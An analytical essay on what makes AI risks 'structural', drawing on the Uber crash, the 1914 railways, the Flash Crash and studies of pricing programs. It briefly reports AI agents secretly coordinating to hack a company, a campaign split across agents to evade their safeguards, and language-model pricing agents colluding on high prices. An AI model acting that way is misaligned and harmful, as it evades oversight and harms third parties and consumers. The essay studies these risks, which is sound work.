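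The same thing happens when he proposes to measure structural risk. His example index has eight variables covering the pace and spread of AI, its commercial and military use, progress and setbacks in AI policy, and how much individuals and organisations depend on it. None measures incentives directly, although he named them as a driver, and none measures the slack between systems. A country could score high because it uses a lot of AI, however tightly its systems are coupled and whether its companies are racing or cooperating.

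Kilian's proposal for simulations is more promising. In an agent-based model, a researcher gives simulated companies, states and individuals rules of behaviour and runs the model thousands of times. The researcher could separate the two meanings of "structure" by changing what each company gains while keeping the connections fixed, then doing the reverse, and comparing how often failures spread.

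The Singapore Consensus has a similar mixture. Its companion report attributes failures among agents to coordination problems, feedback loops and cascades. These terms don't specify whether anyone had a reason to behave differently. Yet its executive summary says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. If so, the difficulty of understanding complex systems was not the main problem in those incidents.

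### Is interaction enough?

Calling a harm structural whenever it emerges from interactions rather than from any one part, as the language of complexity suggests, makes the term too broad. The accident at Three Mile Island emerged from the interaction of a stuck valve, a misleading light and two closed valves. By this definition, every system accident in Perrow's sense would be a structural risk, and calling something a structural risk would no longer imply anything about the pressures on the people involved.

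Recent incidents with AI agents show the same problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and how a hacking group split a campaign among several AI agents to get around their safeguards. One of his lessons is that safe individual agents often do not make a safe group. But a single company ran the OpenAI agents and could restrain them all, so the cause lay in how they interacted, not in divided control among owners. The hacking group's campaign was misuse, because the group arranged the interaction to do harm.

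Hammond and colleagues separate incentives from interaction more carefully than most. They distinguish three ways groups of agents fail, according to the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market. They also list seven risk factors that are "largely independent" of the agents' precise incentives. One is network effects, where a small change to some agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour. Another is destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to each other produce feedback loops.

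On this scheme, the outage in the two-grid example had a feedback loop regardless of the AIs' goals. If both companies mainly want to keep the city supplied, the problem is miscoordination. They can agree that one AI moves power while the other waits, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. If each company cares only about damage to its own line, the problem is conflict. Each has a reason to break the agreement whenever its line gets hot, so the agreement needs enforcement. The sequence of overloads could be the same in both cases.

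This comparison also shows that a risk can be structural in the social sense without opposed incentives. Two companies that want the same thing may still lack an agreed rule, and if neither can inspect or change the other's controller, this division of authority prevents either from fixing the problem alone. The risk is structural in this sense if a feature of social structure explains why the owners acted as they did or why nobody fixed a known danger.

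A risk isn't structural merely because competition led companies to link their systems to save money, since budgets shape every industrial plant. A leak at one of Wolf's refineries, for example, isn't a structural risk just because a tight budget may have led managers to couple the plant more tightly. For a risk to be structural, incentives have to explain more than why the equipment exists. In the calculation with ten companies, they also explain why no company restores its buffer after all ten have begun to lose money.

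### When the parts have goals

The best reply on behalf of the broader definition is that AI agents, unlike valves, choose their actions according to an objective and in response to what other agents do or are likely to do. Each agent is therefore part of the situation that shapes the others' choices, which is much closer to the two petrol stations than to the drain line. If this is right, social structure can exist among machines, and DeepMind was right to include AI systems alongside people and organisations.

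*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that failures to cooperate could be catastrophic even among aligned agents. Hammond and colleagues explain that agents that faithfully serve their own owners can still end up in conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Making each agent more obedient to its owner would not help. The usual models are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the tragedy of the commons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. The calculation with ten companies is an example of the tragedy of the commons.

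The evidence that real agents will behave like this is limited. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* cautions that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will act in real settings. It proposes studying specific properties of agents, some observable in a single agent and others only when agents interact.

The reply also covers only some kinds of automated interdependence. It applies to two AIs that each try to protect their own line and adapt to each other. It doesn't apply to a relay that counts voltage dips, and it applies poorly to agents that all fail because they run the same flawed model. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures under network effects, and they note that in some risks the critical feature is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their objectives. Giving those agents different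 goals would leave the flaw in place. So the reply shows only that a cascade among machines can be structural in the social sense.

The same standard gives different answers for the two events in Virginia. In 2024 the controls that interacted were simple devices with no goals, and judging by the public record, ignorance explains that event about as well as incentives do. By July 2026 the mechanism was public knowledge, but data centres still had the same reasons to protect their own servers, and no rule yet required them to stay connected. Those incentives and the lack of a rule are part of social structure, and they help explain why the danger persisted.

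Part of the delay may instead have been the ordinary engineering time that Savalia described. One test would be whether the sites that could have changed their settings cheaply did so before any rule required it.

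## The case for treating structure as a perspective and not a category

The two Virginia events spread through similar connections, but incentives explain the second better than the first. If each event gets only one label, these two nearly identical failures may have to go in different categories. Defenders of the perspective view think it is a mistake to ask for a single label. "Accident" describes how a failure happened, and "structural" describes why people had built things, or left them, in a way that allowed it, so the same event can be both.

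After a blackout, an engineer can trace the failure from relay to relay while an economist works out what each owner gained from its relay settings. Their findings are compatible, and a regulator who hears only one will overlook some of the remedies. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly accepted this when they wrote that their risk areas overlap. The perspective view goes further by not treating structural risk as an area.

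### Structure as a lens

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Whittlestone propose treating structure as a perspective on any risk. They had been confused about where structural risk ended, especially when an accident or misuse had incentives behind it. An analyst who takes this perspective asks how incentives made harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-meaning people. Clarke and Whittlestone's "structural factors" are incentives, so the perspective covers social structure but not system architecture.

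The lens draws attention to two groups of risks, which match the two directions in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay:

- **AI risks with structural causes.** Researchers who need publications or a reputation release a model, and somebody else uses it to spread misinformation. The last step is misuse, but the pressure to publish came before it. In another example, companies and states hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. This needs neither malice nor incompetence.
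- **Non-AI risks partly caused by AI.** Here the last step need not involve AI. AI might speed up biotechnology that a malicious group then uses, or make large companies easier to coordinate and so make markets more monopolistic.

Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, as Clarke and Whittlestone intended. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because an analyst can look at any risk from a structural perspective. They allowed that someone could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as that person said so and accepted vague boundaries.

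### The Uber crash of 2018

Clarke and Whittlestone's example of a risk that is both structural and an accident is a crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe also used. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg. They called the victim a passenger, but she was a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The difference matters to anyone who, like Perrow, gives special weight to people who never agreed to a risk.

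According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators at first blamed the car's vision, but the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

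The fullest account of the crash came nine months after their essay, in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
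|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The system switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

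Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected the danger, it could have avoided her only by braking harder than Uber allowed, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The commentators who blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right.

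Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that a disabled brake mattered. Uber's system switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The motive is less certain. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Uber said it added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Both explanations are technical, and neither involves rivals or a chief executive.

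Press reports fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account better. Insiders told Business Insider that the car's developers had programmed it not to brake hard in an emergency. According to a reader's summary of that investigation on Slashdot, *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, engineers were under pressure to make the ride smoother before a year-end demonstration. This evidence is second-hand, and much of it comes from unnamed employees. But fear of false alarms and the wish for a smooth demonstration could have led to the same setting.

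Uber's staffing is better evidence of incentives. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system performed. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It later told the NTSB that this let it put more cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log, and that a safety driver emailed concerns to the head of the unit. On the night of the crash, the only person in the car was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or soften the impact.

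Uber also solved the compatibility problem after the crash. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority. So the problem was real but solvable, and Uber had kept testing on public roads without solving it. It is still unclear whether that choice was due to competition, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought, or to ordinary carelessness.

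### Krueger's protest and Clarke's second thoughts

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the crash "could also be well-described as an 'accident risk'", because the engineers had shown some incompetence. Krueger objected in a comment that the engineers must have realised that disabling the brake would probably make the cars less safe. He thought they chose looking good over safety, perhaps telling themselves that it made little difference or that their jobs depended on it.

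The NTSB supports him on one point, that Uber had anticipated the danger. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. But Uber was counting on the driver to intervene, which was a poor safeguard but not a decision to do without one. The board published its findings as an "accident report", though its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable.

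Clarke replied to Krueger that he had never meant the crash was simply an accident, and that he would now write only that it "can partly be described" as one. He had also come to think that talk of structure mostly added a confusing abstraction. The important thing, in his view, was to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often through a mixture of all three. One could call a case structural if it was "mostly" about incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

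His checklist is easier to use than the lens, but all three items are about people's conduct, and none describes how parts connect. An investigator who used it in Tempe would find the distracted driver and the pressure to log miles, but could overlook that the program discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object. In the 2024 Virginia event, where two sensible control schemes interacted, an investigator using the checklist would find very little. Investigators would need a lens for system architecture as well as the one for incentives.

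### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

In his 2023 post, Krueger rejected both "accident" and "misuse" because he thought ordinary self-interest was a more likely source of harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He thought that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did.

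Steven Byrnes could not see why calling something an accident would imply that no one was to blame. He replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that someone who shuts their eyes at the wheel on a dare and drives into a shop has still had an accident. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Shah's example of the Boeing crashes supports the same point.

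Another commenter noted that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame, which is close to Landsberg's reasoning. But in aviation the word covers any unplanned loss, even when someone is to blame. Byrnes accepted that some readers take the word as an excuse and said he would add clarifying words where he could. This part of the dispute is about connotation, and a writer can settle it by stating who was at fault.

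Krueger mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's AI tries to win and the two together kill everyone. Each AI was trying to win, as its designers intended, and neither side need have been malicious, so the case is neither an accident nor misuse. The example is a good argument against having only two categories, but it doesn't by itself support treating structure as a perspective, because a third category, "structural", would also cover it.

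### Grades of fault

Some participants proposed replacing the dichotomy with the grades of fault used in law. Krueger's post included a slide on these grades, adapted from Henry Ashton, and a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed five of them.

| Grade | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | The person wanted the harm (roughly, misuse) |
| Oblique intent | The person knew the harm would come as a side effect |
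| Recklessness | The person knew there was a chance of harm |
| Negligence | The person should have known there was a chance of harm |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know |

These grades of fault cover the ground between villainy and bad luck, where Krueger placed most AI developers. Which grade applies depends heavily on what each person knew. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018; the crash was in March) describes a leaked email that warned Uber's top management about frequent accidents involving its cars. If the managers read it and carried on anyway, their conduct looks more like recklessness than negligence. Yet *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (Insurance Journal, 2019) reports that Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, while the police called the crash "entirely avoidable".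 Prosecutors later charged only the safety driver.

A single event can therefore have a different grade for each person involved, which suits the perspective view. But each grade is a judgment of an individual and leaves out incentives. A manager who takes a known risk under pressure from rivals is as reckless as one who takes it out of boredom, although a change of rules might stop only the first. Rob Bensinger also raised a practical problem with the vocabulary. Researchers who don't feel reckless at work may conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" is meant for somebody else.

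### How much is structural, and who should act?

Krueger recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer on structural risk, although he thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim about proportions that they had ruled out. His inconsistency is understandable, because somebody dividing a fixed budget between engineers and regulators wants to know how much of the problem each can address, and a perspective that applies to every risk gives no such figure. It also doesn't identify who should act. The incentives behind the Uber crash, for example, involved the company's managers, its competitors and a state government that wanted few rules.

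Clarke and Whittlestone replied by comparing remedies instead. One can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, and how much other measures would. Suppose, for illustration, that test cars meet 4,000 hazards a year that they cannot handle themselves, that distracted drivers miss 20% of these, and that no automatic brake is on. An automatic brake would prevent 85% of the resulting crashes, and monitoring the drivers would cut the share they miss to 5%.

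| Measure | Crashes per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | – |
| Turn on the automatic brake | 120 | 85% |
| Monitor the drivers | 200 | 75% |
| Do both | 30 | 96% |
| Require permits, which leads companies with half the hazards to do both | 415 | 48% |

The reductions from the brake and the monitoring sum to 160% of the crashes because some crashes can be prevented by either one. The reductions are therefore not shares of the risk, and adding them up can't show how much of it is "structural". The permit rule works only through the brake and the monitoring, so its effect isn't a separate share either. A regulator could still use the comparison to see that the rule is worth having, and that extending it to every company would be worth about as much again.

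In practice, it is harder to estimate how much a change in incentives would reduce risk than how much an engineering change would. Volvo could simulate its brake, and Uber could simulate its revised software, which it said would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. But nobody simulated how Uber would have acted under less pressure to log miles. An analyst who trusts only measured reductions in risk will tend to favour engineering, whether or not it is the better remedy.

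Comparing remedies also does not settle who should carry them out. The NTSB addressed each recommendation to a named body, although by law it does not assign fault. It asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, Arizona to examine applications before permitting tests, and the federal road safety regulator to require safety assessments from developers and evaluate them. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to examine applications before permitting tests. The NTSB did not have to decide whether the crash was an accident or structural, because each body already had authority over part of the problem.

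## Whether harm spreads through dependencies, shared components or incentives

The Uber crash involved one company's test car. When automated systems with several owners fail together, investigators also have to work out how the harm spread from one system to another. On the accident view, it should spread through connections between the systems, whereas on the structural view it should spread through the owners' incentives.

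### Three channels

Harm can spread through a dependency, when one part fails because another part it relies on has failed. For example, a hospital cannot book patients when the cloud service that runs its booking system is down. Harm can also appear in many places at once because they share a component. If a hundred hospitals use the same scheduling model and it mishandles a public holiday, they will all have empty clinics on the same day, even if their computers are not connected.

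Harm can also spread through incentives, when people or organisations do something harmful because of what others do or may do. If patients hear that appointments are running out, each has a reason to book two, and the appointments then run out even though the booking system works perfectly.

One can tell the channels apart by asking which change would have stopped the harm.

| Channel | Sense of "structure" | Change that would stop the spread |
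|---|---|---|
| Dependency | System architecture | Cut or loosen the connection |
| Shared component | System architecture | Use different components in different places |
| Incentives | Social structure | Change what each actor gains, or what each can expect of the others |

A paper copy of its appointments gives a hospital some protection against a cloud outage. The copy doesn't help with the holiday error, because it contains the same empty clinics, or with double booking, which calls for a limit on appointments per patient.

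Dependencies that look alike can have very different amounts of slack. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* compares a computer virus that attacks an electricity network with one that attacks a gas network. A blackout is almost instantaneous, but gas remains in the pipes after the gas network's controls fail.

### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk with the example of Europe's railways in 1914. On the interpretation they described, the railways worked as intended but helped to cause the First World War, because their interlocking schedules forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise everything or nothing. The historian A. J. P. Taylor stated this view strongly, writing that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*).

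This explanation combines tight coupling with an incentive. The interlocking schedules were tightly coupled because thousands of trains had to use the same lines in a fixed order, so a general who held some of them back would have disrupted the rest. Russia's generals told the tsar that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would spoil a later mobilisation against Germany. The incentive was the fear of mobilising late, since a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised might lose the war in its first weeks.

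Historians dispute how much the schedules constrained anyone. Ham writes in *War by train timetable* that the trains would have been difficult, "though not technically impossible", to stop once they had left, because their departure would provoke the enemy to send its own. That difficulty comes from incentives rather than timetabling.

On 1 August 1914 the German emperor, Wilhelm II, briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and wanted to send his whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise such a move. Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* (1962) that the general in charge of the railways was so offended by this answer that he later published a plan showing how he could have moved four of the seven armies east within two weeks.

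Politicians also reversed their decisions, which is further evidence against Taylor. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and approved it again the next day. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has questioned whether military plans took the decision out of politicians' hands. H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), a forum of diplomatic historians, sets out an argument that Germany was reacting to Russia's moves more than Fritz Fischer, who mainly blamed Germany, had allowed. On this argument, Russia and France were also duplicitous, which suggests that they knew the risks and weren't simply forced along by a timetable.

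A small calculation shows how inflexible railways can give a government a reason to mobilise first. Suppose a government expects that mobilising today would bring a war in which it loses 40 units. If it and its neighbour both wait, it loses nothing, but if it waits and the neighbour mobilises first, it loses 100. It does better by mobilising if it thinks the chance of the neighbour going first is above 40%. Now suppose more flexible railways let a latecomer catch up, so that it loses only 50 by mobilising second. The threshold rises to 80%, and a government that puts the chance at 60% will now wait.

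The railways matter in this calculation because they change how much a government loses by being late. But a government that does not fear its neighbour has no reason to use even the most rigid timetable. The schedules also connected trains within one country, whereas Germany and Russia were connected by what each expected the other to do. The argument for structural risk therefore rests on the incentives, and the coupling between trains explains why those incentives were so strong.

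This also limits how much the historians' dispute, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, weakens their argument. If Moltke was wrong about the trains, the coupling was looser than he thought. But an incentive can rest on a mistaken belief, and a government that believes it can't mobilise halfway will act accordingly. Evidence that governments wanted or accepted war for reasons that had little to do with speed would weaken the example most. Their essay uses the railways only as an illustration, which is about as much as the example can support.

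### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The events of 1914 took days and the actors were governments, whereas in the Flash Crash programs did much of the trading and most of the fall took less than five minutes. The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their account in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). The sequence below comes from its executive summary, as reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

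Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts. Waiting buy orders for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. These orders give a market slack because they can absorb a sale without a large fall in price.

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Automatic reaction or decision |
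|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion | Decision; the program then sells automatically |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 contracts they have just bought; the price falls about 3% | Mostly automatic |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% | Automatic |
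| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, after which the price steadies and recovers | Automatic |
| About 2:45 | Many firms' systems for trading individual shares pause because prices have moved too far | Automatic |
| After 2:45 | Some of these firms offer worse prices or trade less, and many withdraw altogether | Decision |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities go through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values | Automatic, as orders meet almost no buyers or sellers |

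The fund company made its most consequential decision before the crash, when it chose how to sell. In an earlier sale of this size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes.

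Volume was a poor signal of how many contracts the market could absorb. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose although hardly anyone new was buying. In those 15 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts, which would have raised the program's target for the following minute by about 2,400, but they increased their own holdings by only about 200. Nothing had malfunctioned. The program sold at the rate its user had set, and the traders' computers kept their holdings small, as usual.

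The feedback between the selling program and the trading volume is a dependency, and an engineer could remove it by making the program respond to price. Individual shares also fell because trading firms withdrew from the market. After their systems paused, traders had to judge whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them exposed, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers for everyone else's sales and gave the remaining firms more reason to leave.

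Trading pauses had opposite effects depending on who used them. The exchange's five-second pause stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. The firms' own pauses protected each firm but removed its orders from the market when they were needed, much as the data centres' batteries in Virginia protected each building but harmed the grid.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records that identified the accounts behind each trade and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Traditional market makers earn a living by standing ready to buy and sell. High-frequency traders were much more likely than these market makers to take the last 100 contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which imposes a small cost on all slower traders. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that even a small cost leads market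 makers to hold too few contracts to absorb a sudden large sale.

If they are right, incentives had reduced the market's slack long before 2:32 p.m. They could not measure the cost directly because the CFTC closed off academic access to the data after their first results appeared. Their early analysis also supplied part of the regulators' narrative, so the two accounts are not independent. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. That would make misuse part of the explanation, though how much his orders mattered is disputed.

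### Pricing programs that keep prices high

In the price war between two petrol stations, each manager's cut made sense and both lost money. The same readiness to match a rival can also keep prices high. Suppose each station earns 10 a day while both charge a high price and 6 a day while both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns 16 on the first day, a gain of 6. If the rival matches it the next morning, the station then loses 4 a day until prices recover, so after two days of low prices it is worse off than if it had not cut. Prices can therefore stay high, and drivers pay more, without the managers ever speaking to each other.

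Economists have tested whether pricing programs reach this outcome without being instructed to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, both programs received the previous round's prices and chose a price from a list of 15, and each adjusted its later choices according to the profit it made. The programs could not communicate and were not programmed to cooperate.

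The programs' prices settled well above the competitive level, typically earning them 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have made over competing firms. In the main version of the experiment, the share was 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four, so adding competitors reduced the extra profit but did not eliminate it. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This indicates a strategy rather than a failure to learn, because a program that had simply never discovered low prices would not have responded this way.

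The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many to be practical for any real company. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, weakened this objection by giving the pricing decisions to language models, which need no such training. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and seemingly innocent differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. An analysis of the text the models produced suggested that avoiding a price war was one reason for the high prices.

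Both experiments used simulated customers and few sellers. Evidence from real markets is less direct but consistent with their results. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to use changes in how German petrol stations set prices to infer which had adopted pricing software. Among these, profit margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Better demand prediction should also have helped stations without competitors, so weaker competition is the likelier explanation.

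High prices are a modest harm compared with a blackout, but the case shows that harm can arise without a broken component or a dangerous connection. The programs affect each other only by changing the market they both observe, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* classes as indirect interaction. The paper's hypothetical smart grid includes trading agents that collude on energy prices in this way.

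Slack also makes high prices harder to sustain, because it gives a station time to profit from undercutting its rival. If stations could change their prices only once a week, the first to cut its price would gain 6 a day for seven days, or 42 in all, and its rival would have to keep prices low for 11 days to wipe out the gain. Fast reactions between automated systems remove that time and so make collusion easier, just as they make blackouts worse by leaving no time to respond.

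### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies that run their agents on the same AI model share a component, but even companies that buy different models may share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and on a task of screening job applications. On one of the sets, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have matched about 33% of the time.

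Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. An operator who buys from two vendors to have a backup may therefore get less protection than expected.

Shared errors weaken a vote among AI systems just as they weaken a backup. Suppose five AI systems each check whether a power line can take more load, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides.

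| Errors | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9% |
| Half of each system's errors come from a cause that affects all five | 5.1% |
| All errors are common to all five | 10% |

The 60% that Kim and colleagues measured can't be used directly in this table, because it is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Answering test questions is also very different from operating a grid. Their result is still good evidence against assuming that separate models fail independently.

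Shared components can cause harm even in systems that are not connected. Controllers running the same model in ten unconnected grids could all misjudge the same kind of heatwave. No grid's failure would cause another's, so there would be no cascade, and a buffer between the grids would not reduce the number of failures. If the grids were linked, a buffer would stop the failures from spreading further.

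*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too alike, whereas Perrow's "tight coupling" means a lack of slack between parts. Two identical agents on different continents may have no effect on each other, while a relay and a battery controller with nothing in common can be tightly coupled because one reacts to the other within milliseconds. Readers who confuse the two terms may choose the wrong remedy, such as adding slack when the problem is similarity, or buying a second brand when the problem is a lack of slack.

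Agents can also become more alike by depending on each other. The same study describes language models that train on uncorrected web text written by other models, so that errors accumulate and the models and the web both get worse. Here the dependency gradually creates the shared flaw, and people could interrupt this by checking the text before training.

### Where the channels mix

Asking which change would have stopped the harm works well for identifying how it spread at a single step. In the Flash Crash, a different signal would have kept the selling program from speeding up as volume rose, with no change in anyone's incentives. When two pricing programs keep prices high, there is no faulty connection to repair, so a regulator would have to make undercutting profitable or forbid the programs from responding to each other. When separate systems run the same model, switching some of them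 to a model with different errors would help more than repairing a connection or changing incentives.

Whole events are harder to classify. In the same crash, the selling program's feedback fits the accident view, and the firms' withdrawal a few minutes later fits the structural view. Classifying the entire crash as one or the other requires deciding which steps mattered most, and the regulators' sequence of events doesn't show that.

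Sometimes a single step belongs to two channels. The fall in futures reached the stock market through arbitrageurs, traders who bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares. Shares followed futures down by about 3% within minutes. This looks like a dependency between the two markets, but the connection consisted of people and programs trading for profit. A rule that blocked the trade would have cut the connection, and so would a tax that made it unprofitable, so under the test the step counts as both a dependency and an incentive.

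Incentives can also shape dependencies and shared components, as when hospitals all choose the cheapest scheduling model. The reverse happened in 1914, when the architecture of the railways shaped the incentives of governments.

For mixed steps, it helps to ask whether a repair would last. Nobody gains from a selling program that speeds up when other people trade the same contracts back and forth, so a fund company that fixed this fault would have no reason to bring it back. Traders do gain from price differences between futures and shares, so if a regulator closed one route between the two markets and left the profit in place, they would look for another.

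## Whether one actor could have prevented the harm

If a regulator closes one route between two markets, it prevents the losses that would have passed along that route, but the markets may still be almost as likely to fall together. The result of the single-actor test likewise depends on whether it is applied to one harm or to the risk of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version applies to the level of risk, whereas the version from Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind applies to harms. The two versions give opposite answers for a system accident.

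### One harm or the level of risk

Suppose that at a chemical plant a pump stops, a gauge sticks and a cleaner has left a valve open. Any two of these would be harmless, but the three together release a cloud of gas. The cleaner could have prevented the release by closing the valve. Shah and colleagues exclude harms that one such change would have prevented, so this harm is not structural in their sense. But the plant could also fail through many other combinations of faults, which closing the valve would not prevent. The level of risk would stay basically the same, so the harm is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. Three Mile Island fits this pattern, since one operator could have ended the accident by closing a backup valve.

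The DeepMind version also has trouble with standard examples of structural risk. The tsar could perhaps have prevented war in the summer of 1914 by keeping to his decision to cancel general mobilisation. The danger of war would have remained, because the governments would still have feared each other and stood to gain by moving first.

Shah and colleagues could reply that by "harms" they mean kinds of harm, such as wars between great powers or regional blackouts, in which case the two versions agree. But their phrase "would not have been prevented" suggests events that have already happened, and somebody investigating a blackout will probably read it that way.

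Their summary chart has a third version, in which structural harms are those "where no single agent is at fault". The cleaner could have prevented the release, but he may not be at fault if nobody had told him that the valve mattered. Somebody can also be at fault for a harm they couldn't have prevented, like a trader who spreads a false rumour about a bank that was about to fail anyway.

The version about risk is more useful for policy, because a rule written after an accident has to prevent the next one, which may happen differently.

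### A thousand pathways

The two versions can be far apart. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pathways to disaster, each a different combination of failures with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year. The total chance of a disaster is then about 1% a year, and the chance of at least one in 40 years is about 33% (1 − 0.99^40).

| Change | Chance of disaster per year | Chance over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
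| None | 1% | 33% |
| Close the one pathway that caused an accident | 0.999% | 33% |
| Close ten pathways every year | Falls from 1% to 0.6% | 28% |
| Replace a valve that 300 pathways run through | 0.7% | 24% |
| Add slack throughout, so that operators stop nine in ten failures on every pathway | 0.1% | 4% |

Closing one pathway removes 0.001 of a percentage point from the yearly risk. The investigators who recommend this are right that it would have prevented the accident, but the plant remains almost exactly as dangerous as before. If the device that closes the pathway also opens two new ones, a danger Perrow describes in *Normal Accidents*, the plant ends up with 1,001 pathways instead of 1,000. A redesign that adds slack makes every pathway less likely, including those nobody has discovered.

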